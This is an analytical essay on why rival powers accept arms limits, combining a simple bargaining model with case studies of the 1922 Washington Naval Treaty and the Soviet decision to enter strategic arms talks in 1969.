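# Parity, fear of falling behind and when rival powers accept arms limits

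## What it means to be ahead, behind or level in arms talks

In arms control, states that might fight one another try to agree on limits to their weapons. Great powers have signed limits on battleships, nuclear missiles and missile defences, and some analysts now want similar rules for the computing power that trains advanced artificial intelligence. Agreement is hard to explain because in most of these rivalries one side has more of the weapon or resource than the other. It seems that the leader, the side ahead on whatever measure the two are using, has no reason to stop and the follower has no reason to accept staying behind for good.

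Walter Clemens's encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes a pattern in Cold War diplomacy. American officials, whose country often led in technology and wealth, proposed to freeze the existing balance. Russian governments, which usually lagged, often proposed to ban new weapons, including ones they did not yet have. If everyone's weapons were of the same quality, Russia's size would allow it the larger army. Each proposal suited the side that made it, and the other side could see why.

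Parity is rough equality in the arms or capabilities that the two sides count, though they may well disagree about what to count. A freeze keeps each side at its present level and so preserves any gap between them. A ratio limit sets fixed, unequal shares, such as 5:5:3 among three navies.

### Three answers to the puzzle

One common answer is that states accept limits when they are level, because neither has a lead to protect and equal limits lower neither side's rank. If this is right, talks should fail while the gap is wide, begin once the follower has nearly caught up, and end in roughly equal numbers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, grants that some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity. But Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that one mistake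 in the American policy debate is the belief that states must be at rough parity before they will want limits.

Their alternative is close to another view, that states settle when they are ahead because a treaty can preserve a lead more cheaply than a race can. On this view, the leader would propose limits, and the terms would be a freeze or an unequal ratio. The follower may dislike the terms but sign anyway if refusing would be worse. Egel and Vaynman point to the Treaty of Versailles, under which Germany disarmed and remained a sovereign country, and to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran curtailed its programme in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. These cases show that unequal agreements exist, but they are weaker evidence about two powers in the middle of a race, since Germany had just lost a war and Iran was compensated with trade rather than arms concessions.

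The third answer is that states accept limits when they fear falling behind. On this view, a state's current rank matters less than how it expects that rank to change. A leader may want limits because its rival is building faster, and a follower may want them because its rival is about to deploy something it cannot match. Interest in talks should then rise and fall with news about factories, budgets and weapons tests, and the side with the worse forecast should be keener to negotiate. This answer is harder to check than the other two because it requires evidence of what officials expected at the time.

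The answers also overlap. Two powers at parity may each fear that the other is about to pull ahead, so a treaty between them could result from parity or from that fear. Knowing that their numbers were level on the day they signed is not enough to tell which.

### What the parties want from a limit

The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies", as Egel and Vaynman quote it, so long as the aim is to make war less likely, to make it less violent if it comes, or to reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. The definition doesn't require equality, so a lopsided deal counts if it serves one of those aims. Other writers of the period defined arms control differently. Michael Krepon's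 *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects several of their definitions, including one by Henry Kissinger, who saw the task as maintaining an equilibrium between the two sides' retaliatory forces.

Schelling and Halperin's view was bolder than it now sounds. Looking back in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis notes that even hardened cold warriors would have agreed that the superpowers shared some interests. Schelling and Halperin's new claim was that hostile states nearly always share important interests in military policy itself, where common sense suggested that their interests conflicted most.

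Rival powers often fail to act on their interest in limiting arms, partly because of the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain saw its large navy as protection for its shipping lanes. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the British tended to overlook that their own fleet held German trade and colonies hostage. A state that is behind may see its rival's lead as a threat even when the rival considers it defensive, and a freeze would make that threat permanent.

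Jervis's article uses two games to separate fear from greed as reasons to arm. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter's first choice is to catch the stag together, and a hunter chases a rabbit only for fear that another will do so first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to arm while the other disarms, so greed is a motive as well as fear. Cooperation can break down even in the Stag Hunt, so states may fail to freeze the status quo when all of them want to. Sometimes officials do not even see the option. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked three outcomes: Britain builds a line, Russia builds one, or both build and end up poorer and no safer. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

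A state's margin for error matters as well. When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, both sides were looking at the same balance but disagreed about how much safety it provided. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

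The aims behind a treaty also differ. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims and ties each to a theory of why wars happen.

- **Disarmament** follows from the belief that arms industries and their allies push governments towards war. The goal is fewer weapons and a weaker lobby for them.
- **Stability** follows from the belief that certain weapons cause wars, above all those that reward whoever strikes first. The goal is to limit those weapons and leave alone the ones that help a defender.
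- **Advantage** follows from the belief that certain states cause wars. The goal is to keep the more peaceful powers ahead of the dangerous ones.

The importance of a gap between leader and follower depends on whether the aim of arms control is disarmament, stability or advantage. Supporters of disarmament can accept a gap as long as the totals fall. Those who want stability care whether either side could gain by attacking first, and two unequal forces can be stable if both could survive an attack and strike back. Only those who seek advantage want the gap itself. Governments mix these aims. In a memorandum of May 1969 that Maurer quotes, Kissinger hoped for an agreement with Moscow that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

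Both sides must agree to a treaty, however, and Maurer gives several reasons why a state might accept terms that favour its rival. The rival may have tricked it. Its own leader may be politically weak and need the credit for a deal at home. The treaty may give each side a different kind of advantage, as when one navy gets more battleships and the other gets a promise that no one will fortify bases near its waters. Or the two sides may disagree about the treaty's long-term effects, each thinking it has the better deal. Some critics doubt that these reasons matter much, because they think negotiations only ratify the existing balance. If they are right, a freeze is the natural form of every arms treaty, and the main obstacle is the objection of the state that is behind.

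### A simple bargaining model

A simple calculation shows when that objection should prevail. The method comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which the political scientist Fearon (1995) tries to explain why states fight when fighting is costly for both. He imagines two sides that must divide $100. If they go to war instead of agreeing, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The cost of fighting creates this bargaining range. But if each side is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

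Coe and Vaynman (2020) observe that arming is puzzling for the same reason as war: the parties could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save the expense. The same model therefore applies to arming, where the bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to continued racing. The following example uses invented numbers and does not represent any actual rivalry.

The two sides are A and B, and their combined arms total 100. A treaty would give A a share of *s*. After a race, A expects to hold a share of *pA*, while B expects A to hold *pB*. The costs of racing, *cA* for A and *cB* for B, are measured in points of share, so a side with a cost of 5 would give up five points to avoid the race.

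Racing is worth *pA* − *cA* to A, so A accepts a treaty if *s* is at least that much. B receives 100 − *s* from the treaty and expects 100 − *pB* − *cB* from the race, so B accepts if *s* is at most *pB* + *cB*. The bargaining range therefore runs from *pA* − *cA* to *pB* + *cB*. It exists whenever *pA* − *pB* is no greater than *cA* + *cB*, which means the two sides' disagreement about how the race would end is no larger than the combined cost of running it.

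Suppose that A holds 60 of the 100 today. A freeze then means *s* = 60, and equal limits mean *s* = 50.

| Situation | *pA* | *pB* | Cost to each | Range for *s* | Freeze at 60 | Equal limits at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower catching up | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 to 55 | B refuses | Both accept |
| Leader pulling away, cheap race | 70 | 70 | 5 | 65 to 75 | A refuses | A refuses |
| Leader pulling away, costly race | 70 | 70 | 15 | 55 to 85 | Both accept | A refuses |
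| Each side optimistic | 60 | 45 | 5 | None | B refuses | A refuses |

When the follower, B, is catching up, it does better to wait than to accept a freeze, because a freeze would leave it with 40 and it expects the race to be worth 45 after costs. A, the leader, should accept equal limits out of fear of losing its lead anyway. The limits would take ten points from A, but the race would take the same ten points and another five in costs.

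The positions reverse when both sides expect the leader to pull away and racing costs little. B would now gladly accept a freeze, which gives it 40 rather than the 25 it expects from racing. It would even accept a ratio limit of 70 to 30. A refuses to stop at 60 because the race is worth 65 to it. Daley describes the same problem for AI: if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, a country that expects to lag may welcome mutual monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part.

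If the cost of racing triples from 5 to 15, A values the race at 55 instead of 65 and will accept a freeze at 60, even though the forecast has not changed. This works only if A's own cost rises. If A's cost stays at 5 while B's rises to 25, the range of deals both would accept runs from 65 to 95, so a freeze at 60 still fails. A higher cost for the side that is behind makes it accept worse terms but does not make the leader more willing to stop.

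The burden of an arms race includes much more than money. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) ranks the expense of the weapons below the risk that unlimited competition ends in a major crisis or a war. He argues that this risk became vivid to Cold War leaders only with the Cuban missile crisis, and that the great powers of the 2020s showed little interest in talks because nothing comparable had frightened them. In the model, such a scare could suddenly turn a light burden into a heavy one, even if the rivals' arsenals stayed the same.

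In the last row, no deal satisfies both sides. A expects to keep its 60, while B expects to overtake it and leave it with 45. After costs, A wants at least 55 and B wants at least 50, which adds up to 105, more than the 100 available. At least one of them is wrong about the future. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should make the same forecast, so a lasting disagreement must come from one side knowing things the other does not. A side cannot easily resolve this by telling its rival what it knows, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. Weisiger adds that a government which looks eager to negotiate may convince its rival that it will make concessions elsewhere to get a deal. Shared pessimism makes agreement easier. If A feared that it would end with 45 and B feared that A would reach 60, with costs of 5 each, both would accept any share for A from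 40 to 65, which includes both a freeze and equal limits.

Today's balance affects each side's decision only indirectly. A freeze sets *s* at the present share, and the balance may also influence what each side expects. If the two powers start level at 50 but both still expect A to reach 70 in a cheap race, the range of shares both would accept is still 65 to 75, so A would refuse equal limits despite parity. Explaining why a particular treaty succeeded therefore requires knowing the expected trend, the cost of racing as each government saw it, and the terms offered. The first two are often hard to recover. Maurer notes how few documents historians have from the Soviet side.

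A range also does not determine where in it the parties will settle. The range from 55 to 85 leaves them thirty points to haggle over, and each side may hold out for the end that favors it.

### What the model leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that A will hold the share agreed in the treaty. Suppose instead that the follower is catching up, the two are about to sign equal limits, and B suspects that A will secretly keep its 60. That exceeds B's ceiling of 55, so B will refuse the deal, even though honest equal limits would suit both. How much this matters depends on how long a state has to respond once it discovers a breach. Jervis argues that states able to survive being cheated can trust more, and that a series of small steps is safer than one large exchange because each betrayal then does little harm. However, Egel and Vaynman point out that Soviet violations of two earlier agreements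 did not prevent the missile treaty of 1987.

Inspection is the obvious remedy for suspicion, but it can also expose a state's military secrets. According to Clemens, the superpowers also disagreed about its timing: Washington usually wanted inspection before disarmament, and Moscow wanted it afterward. Better inspection can make an agreement possible where mistrust would otherwise prevent one, but it cannot help if one side would still rather race when both believe each other completely. Daley also stresses this limit for AI agreements.

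Fearon acknowledges that he also simplifies by treating each state as a single person with a single forecast. He sets aside leaders who profit from a conflict while others bear the losses, though he calls such cases very important in practice. Negotiators have to reach agreement at home as well as abroad. Two ministries may estimate *pA* differently, and a legislature may reject terms that the president prefers to racing. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine any American president reaching an arms agreement without opposition from a significant faction in Congress.

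In the model, each point of share is also worth the same, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons. Some scholars Maurer surveys think a small arsenal deters as well as a large one, so most of the share is worth very little. Others think even a marginal advantage can have disproportionately large effects. The assumption would also fail for a technology that gave its first owner a lasting monopoly, because the last few points before the monopoly would be worth more than all the rest.

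Finally, rivals need something to count when they compare their forces. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of the Soviet-American nuclear competition with an Anglo-French naval race of the nineteenth century, uses the term "force equivalence" for the standard by which each rival judges its strength against the other's. This standard need not be equality. Britain, for example, long aimed for a fleet as strong as those of the next two naval powers together. Rivals with incompatible standards may find no treaty that satisfies both. They can also disagree about what to count. If one side counts missiles and finds a lead of 60 to 40, while the other adds bombers and finds the two level, an agreement to "freeze the present balance" would mean something different to each.

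Even an accurate count of the weapons each side would give up may not show which side would gain. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States, which had more long-range bombers, proposed that both superpowers scrap obsolescent ones. It would have scrapped more aircraft than the Soviet Union, but *To Arms Control or Not* concludes that the deal would have widened the American advantage, and that the American lead in bombers probably shaped the offer.

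## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The ranking of the world's navies in 1921 depended on whether one counted ships afloat or ships under construction. Britain had the most capital ships afloat. These were battleships and battle cruisers, the heavily gunned ships by which admirals measured a fleet. The United States had the most under construction and could afford to keep building the longest. Japan was third in capital ships afloat but second in those under construction. In February 1922 the three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy that set American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. The limits lasted until the end of 1936.

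### Three balances

The best figures come from the plan that Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, presented at the opening of the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) lists what each navy would scrap and keep. Adding the two gives each navy's total before any cuts.

| Thousands of tons | Britain | United States | Japan |
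|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships | 1,016 | 728 | 460 |
| Ships on order or under construction | 172 | 618 | 289 |
| Total if all were finished | 1,188 | 1,346 | 749 |
| To scrap or cancel under Hughes's plan | 583 | 846 | 449 |
| To keep | 604 | 501 | 300 |

The first row overstates Britain's tonnage, because some of its older ships had already been sent for scrapping. The second row includes the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that was practically finished, and two Japanese battle cruisers that existed only as stockpiled material. Japan had 63 percent of the American tonnage in completed ships, a few points more with the *Mutsu*, and 56 percent if both countries finished everything in the table. Counting different ships could therefore justify quite different ratios.

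The third balance, the capacity to go on building, cannot be measured in tonnage, but nobody doubted that the United States led. The British Admiralty projected that the United States would stay ahead in an all-out race. By November 1921 Washington had spent more than $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships, all from a programme Congress had authorised in 1916, and some were over 80 percent complete.

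### What each government feared

Britain led in ships afloat but expected to lose that lead. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), a collection of essays by historians of the several powers, shows how expensive a naval race looked from London. In 1919 Admiral Sir John Jellicoe recommended 12 new capital ships to keep up with the Americans. He also wanted a fleet of 16 in the Pacific to match Japan, at a running cost of £14 million a year. The government owed American lenders a huge war debt and was trying to cut spending. Even so, during the winter of 1920-21 the cabinet reluctantly concluded that it would have to build if talks failed. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, said that entering a race with the United States could be "the biggest decision they had taken since 1914".

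Britain had already tried twice to restrain American naval building without conceding equality. After the war it cancelled three ships of the *Hood* class, hoping the United States would slow its own programme, but the Americans kept building. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Lloyd George sought a naval agreement that would keep Britain first and threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations without one. The attempt failed because the two governments could not agree on the relative size of their fleets. In 1921 Hughes offered equality, which the Admiralty by then regarded as its minimum.

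Japanese naval leaders had planned against the United States since 1907. They wanted eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, the "eight-eight" fleet, to make the United States hesitate to go to war over East Asia. But the Americans could outbuild them. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, judges that Japan's relative strength would have fallen sharply if the building race had continued. Before the conference, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, had signalled that he could give up the eight-eight fleet. His navy's condition was 70 percent of American capital ship strength, which its planners considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

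It is harder to establish what the American administration feared. In one common account, Warren Harding's government expected Congress to refuse the money to finish the 1916 ships, and so offered to scrap them while they still had bargaining value. Congress had disapproved of a further expansion that President Wilson proposed in 1919. But that expansion would have added new ships, and Congress's opposition to it did not mean it would abandon a battleship that was four-fifths built. Harding called for "a big navy" in December 1920, and through his first hundred days in office he seemed set on completing the programme. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, thought the new administration could hardly avoid finishing ships already laid down. The American navy's General Board insisted that any agreement should allow the United States to finish them.

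Harding's opening address to the conference dwelt on the expense of armaments and on the public's wish for fewer of them. That is good evidence of political pressure to save money, but it doesn't show that the yards were about to stop work. The fear of Congress is more convincing as an explanation of why Washington did not want a second programme after the first.

### The bargain

Hughes kept his plan secret until he presented it. Ferris describes Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, working out his country's policy while he waited to reply. The United States would scrap all 15 of its unfinished ships and 15 old ones. Britain would give up four planned ships and 19 old ones. Japan would give up seven new ships, counting the *Mutsu*, and ten old ones, and would drop plans for eight more that it had not begun to build. The cuts would total almost 1.88 million tons.

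After that, nobody would build a capital ship for ten years. Replacements could then displace no more than 35,000 tons each. The Spectator (1921) gave the eventual limits on total tonnage as 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

The cut was much deeper than the delegations had expected. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, John H. Maurer argues that a managed build-up was more likely, in which the Americans would have finished the 1916 ships, the British would have built eight to 12 in response, and the Japanese would have completed a reduced version of their own programme. Such a treaty might have had the same ratio, but at a far higher cost.

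Kato Tomosaburo accepted the plan in principle. According to The Spectator, he told the conference that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. But Japan objected to 60 percent, and within days he told the press that its geographical position justified a slightly higher proportion.

Hughes replied through his ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram of November 1921, he wrote that he had based Japan's ratio on existing strength, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships, rather than choosing a ratio himself. By that measure Japan's share was nearer 50 percent than 60, and he considered the offer generous. He warned that if governments began to argue from their national needs instead, they would return to competitive building. Counting unfinished ships favored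 the United States, which had the most under construction. A count of completed ships would have brought Japan fairly close to the 70 percent it wanted.

On 2 December Admiral Kato Tomosaburo met Hughes and Balfour. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936, contains long extracts from the minutes. Kato said he believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical case. He needed a way to justify 60 percent at home and asked the other two for suggestions. He himself suggested that the United States agree not to strengthen its bases at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii, because, he said, news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands unfortified.

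Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He had earlier suggested letting either country fortify after giving notice, with the other then free to leave the naval agreement. He eventually said he might consider a ban, but only if Japan accepted both the American naval plan and a separate pact on the Pacific among Britain, France, Japan and the United States. The final article froze bases across much of the western Pacific but did not cover Hawaii.

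Japan consented as part of that wider settlement. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, Warren reported that Foreign Minister Uchida had taken the question of the ratio away from the naval experts. Uchida told the emperor's Privy Council that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The council understood that the government would not insist on 70 percent, and nobody raised the point.

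The *Mutsu* was still in dispute. It had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just entered service, and Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for it. According to the Press Association's report of 14 December, *The Naval Ratio*, Hughes agreed that Japan could keep the ship after a long meeting with Balfour and the admiral. To compensate, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. All the ceilings rose by 5 percent, which preserved the ratio.

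The French and Italian shares were settled last because Hughes had postponed them, as the war had distorted the state of both fleets. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that the French ambassador told Hughes on 5 December that France feared others would settle some principle to its disadvantage. France asked for 350,000 tons, more than Japan was getting, but accepted half of that and equality with Italy after British and American pressure and concessions on smaller ships.

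| Final ceilings, tons | Capital ships | Ratio | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Hughes had also proposed a 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain wanted more cruisers than that for its empire, and France wanted submarines, so the treaty did not limit the number of these ships. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

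### What the decoded cables changed

Throughout these talks, Hughes's delegation was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, often called the American Black Chamber, had broken the code, and the U.S. Army credits it with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages. Some of these gave the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, so Hughes knew that Japan would come down to 60 percent if he held firm. HistoryNet credits the bureau with pushing Japan from 70 percent to 60, a difference it equates to three battleships. That number seems too high, because under the final ceilings the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size.

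Ferris is more cautious. He thinks the cables helped the Americans, and notes that officers in both navies believed the difference between the two ratios might decide a war. But he thinks 5:5:3 might have come about anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it from strong positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams. The bureau was of little use against Britain, whose secret codes it could not read.

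The diplomatic record supports the cautious view. On 2 December Kato Tomosaburo was already asking the opposing negotiators how he could defend 60 percent in Japan, a strong hint that he was prepared to accept it. Soon afterwards Warren learned through ordinary diplomacy that the foreign minister meant to yield. Decoded cables probably made Hughes more confident and less willing to compromise at 65 percent. They cannot explain why Japan preferred 60 percent to no treaty, or account for Hughes's basic plan, which dated from before the conference.

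### Who gave up what

One reading of the treaty is that the United States traded away a lead it would never have built. The same suspicion applies to the missile-defence programme it bargained with in 1972. Bruce Berkowitz, whose book *Calculated Risks* Goldstein and Maurer discuss, goes further and argues that domestic politics would have stopped the great powers from spending heavily on battleships anyway, so the treaty may have been irrelevant.

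John H. Maurer replies that this view relies on hindsight. Two British attempts at an agreement had failed in 1919, and in 1921 Lloyd George stayed home, partly because he had little hope for the conference and partly because he was negotiating over Ireland. British ministers were comparing the situation to the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, and Winston Churchill wanted to announce about four new capital ships a year.

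American shipbuilding after 1922 offers some support to Berkowitz. The treaty left the United States free to build cruisers, but it built few, while Britain and Japan built many. Ferris puts the real balance later in the decade at almost 5-4-3, in Britain's favour. A country that would not pay for cruisers might not have paid for a third wave of battleships either. But this is evidence about new programmes in the later 1920s, after the treaty had eased tensions. It is much weaker evidence about ships on which the Americans had already spent $330 million by 1921. Some of the lead that Hughes gave up was probably real, but the part that lay further in the future is more doubtful.

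The other reading, which fits the tonnage figures, is that Japan accepted inferiority because a race would have left it worse off. Finishing every ship in the first table would have left Japan with 56 percent of the American tonnage, at great expense and with the Americans free to start again. The treaty gave it 60 percent at once. Ferris concludes that Japan did better on naval matters than either Britain or the United States, and that its real sacrifice was on the Asian mainland. He adds that Japan scrapped far less, even in relative terms. On Hughes's opening figures, though, Japan stood to lose 60 percent of its tonnage built and building, nearly as large a share as the United States (63 percent) and a larger one than Britain (49 percent).

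The two readings are compatible, because Japan acted on what its ministers thought the Americans would build. If Harding privately doubted that Congress would keep funding construction while Tokyo and London expected it to, each government was pessimistic about its own prospects, which in the bargaining model widens the range of terms they can all accept. Hughes would also have had good reason to make his offer before anyone could test whether Congress would pay.

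Britain fits neither reading. Its fleet was still more than a quarter of a million tons larger than that of the United States, but it accepted equality because it expected to fall behind. It also gave up its alliance with Japan. Yet in private both the British and the American navies agreed that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea.

The ban on new bases was a short part of the treaty, but it was important to Japan. American war plans called for the battle fleet to advance across the Pacific, where it would need somewhere to refuel and repair. Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, considers that the treaty made an offensive across the ocean infeasible for either navy. A Japanese fleet 60 percent the size of the American one was in a much stronger position near its own coast than it would have been off California. The Americans may again have given up something they were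 not going to use. Pell records that in 1936 Admiral Standley, the chief of naval operations, observed that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them.

### How the ratio came apart

The Japanese navy had split before its delegates got home. Kato Tomosaburo's followers, later known as the Treaty Faction, held that Japan could not afford a war with the United States and should therefore avoid one. The Fleet Faction gathered around Kato Kanji, Kato Tomosaburo's chief naval adviser at Washington, who thought such a war inevitable. Both groups knew that American industry was far larger than Japan's. The Treaty Faction saw this as a reason to accept limits, but the Fleet Faction thought Japan needed a higher ratio at the start of a war, especially in smaller ships, because the Americans could build those so quickly once it began.

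The cuts won supporters for Kato Kanji. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before it, and many serving officers lost their careers. In February 1923 a new national defence policy named the United States as the first hypothetical enemy of both army and navy. Kato Tomosaburo, by then prime minister and gravely ill, reluctantly consented to the policy and died that August.

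Kato Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in 1926 and drilled it relentlessly at night to make up for Japan's lower ratio under the treaty. In August 1927 four cruisers collided on a moonless night, causing 120 casualties. Afterward, Kato told his commanders that the navy must train even harder.

By then the competition had moved to cruisers. The treaty powers, without France or Italy, met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to limit them. Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to every class of ship, but at a total tonnage that no American government was willing to pay for. The Americans wanted a total that Congress would fund, which meant that Britain would have to make cuts. The two countries also disagreed about how many heavy cruisers each should have. Japan wanted a ratio of 70 percent. A senior American adviser, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, had told its delegates that if they did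 not accept 60 percent, the United States would impose it through an arms race "backed by its unlimited wealth". The conference broke up over the disagreement between Britain and the United States, whose battle fleets were equal, before the dispute with Japan came to a head.

The London conference of 1930 went better. Britain, Japan and the United States put off building replacement battleships until 1936 and at last limited their smaller ships. Japan got equality in submarines. The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, but the Americans promised not to start their last three until it was about to end. In practice, this gave Japan almost the 70 percent it wanted, both in heavy cruisers and lighter warships as a whole. Ferris finds that Japan's modern heavy cruisers also displaced about a third more than its navy admitted, whether from cheating or inexperience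 in design, which raised its share of lighter warships to about 76 percent.

The naval staff in Tokyo fought the treaty anyway, but Prime Minister Hamaguchi overrode them. This time the British were reading the telegrams, including those that the Japanese admirals and diplomats hid from one another. Japanese newspapers found out that British and American envoys had pressed Tokyo to settle, and around the same time the story of Yardley's bureau became public. Ferris thinks these revelations discredited both treaties in Japan, along with the liberal politicians who had signed them.

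Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931. Early in 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota, told parliament that he doubted whether it was rational to limit navies by ratios at all, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality at a second London conference, did not get it, and walked out in January 1936. The treaty expired on 31 December that year.

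### Whether unequal terms caused the collapse

Japanese officers resented the ratio. A 1923 navy study considered demanding equality at the next conference and settling for 80 percent. But the navy rejected that idea and kept 70 percent, still an unequal ratio, as its goal for the rest of the decade. Some of the officers' anger was over lost careers and cancelled ships, and equal limits would have caused that anger too.

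The timing also fits poorly with the view that inequality brought the treaty down. Between 1922 and 1930, opposition in Japan's navy hardened even as the real balance moved in Japan's favour. France and Italy had equal ceilings in capital ships, but they could not settle their differences over new construction and stayed out of the main London limits.

Changes outside the treaty seem to have mattered more. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May stresses that the settlements of the 1920s all depended on the American economy, and the Depression removed that support. Japan's new aims in China also clashed with the political agreements that had made 60 percent tolerable. The ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that everyone could understand, and they used it. It probably did not cause the shift in Japanese politics, but made the treaty harder to defend afterward.

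Japan's expectations of a race may also have changed. In 1921 its ministers had to consider 15 unfinished American ships. A decade later the United States had failed to build even what the treaty allowed, so the threat that once made 60 percent look attractive had faded. Ferris argues that a breakdown at London in 1930 would have been better for everyone, because Britain and the United States would have resumed building battleships and Japan would have seen how far it could fall behind. His argument assumes that both countries' legislatures would have found the money in the first years of the Depression, which is a lot to assume given how reluctant Congress had been to pay for cruisers.

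With the ratio gone, Britain proposed in 1936 to renew only the ban on Pacific fortifications. The American officials in Pell's memorandum believed Japan wanted this too, and none of them expected the United States to fortify the Philippines. They still decided to refuse, because the ban had been a concession to win Japan's agreement to the wider settlement, and Japan was now offering nothing in return.

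## Why the Soviet Union entered strategic arms talks in 1969

At the end of 1966 the Soviet Union had about a quarter as many long-range missile launchers as the United States. By the end of 1972 it had a fifth more than the United States. During those six years Soviet leaders put off an American offer of talks, then accepted it, and in May 1972 they signed a freeze on missile launchers negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Soviet interest in talks rose along with the number of Soviet launchers, so the usual explanation is that Moscow agreed to negotiate once it had caught up, or could see that it soon would.

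A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but not missiles in storage or the warheads inside a nose cone.

### From offer to signature

The United States proposed talks just as its lead began to shrink. On 10 November 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said publicly that the Soviet Union had started to deploy a defence against missiles. On 6 December he added that it appeared to be building land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at a faster rate. Both statements appear in the Office of the Historian's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Posts*. Garthoff's *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry by a historian who had served with the American delegation, dates the first proposal of talks to that December.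 American officials told reporters they feared that both countries would spend billions of dollars and end up where they had started, according to The Press' *U.S. Wants A Halt To Arms Race* (1966).

President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967 to propose discussions on curbing the arms race. Kosygin's reply of 27 February, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letters, committed him to very little. He wrote that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views". The two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, but set no date for talks. In December, American officials and Soviet specialists preparing for a visit to Moscow wrote in their notes, now at the National Security Archive, that the American proposal for a meeting still stood and the next step was up to the Soviet side. According to the Office of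 the Historian, Soviet leaders delayed throughout this period by linking arms talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East.

Johnson tried again on 2 May 1968. Kosygin replied warmly on 21 June, and Johnson suggested the next day that they jointly announce talks on 1 July. Kosygin agreed on 27 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. The negotiations were to open at a summit in September, but Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, on the eve of the summit's announcement, and the plan collapsed. Richard Nixon won the presidency in November and wanted to review American policy first. The delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969, and Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

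The table shows the two missile forces alongside these dates. Its figures are end-of-year estimates based largely on American military and intelligence records. SLBMs are ballistic missiles launched from submarines.

| End of year | US ICBM | US SLBM | US total | Soviet ICBM | Soviet SLBM | Soviet total | Soviet total as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,004 | 560 | 1,564 | 333 | 78 | 411 | 26 |
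| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 701 | 87 | 788 | 46 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 909 | 138 | 1,047 | 61 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 | 1,053 | 221 | 1,274 | 75 |
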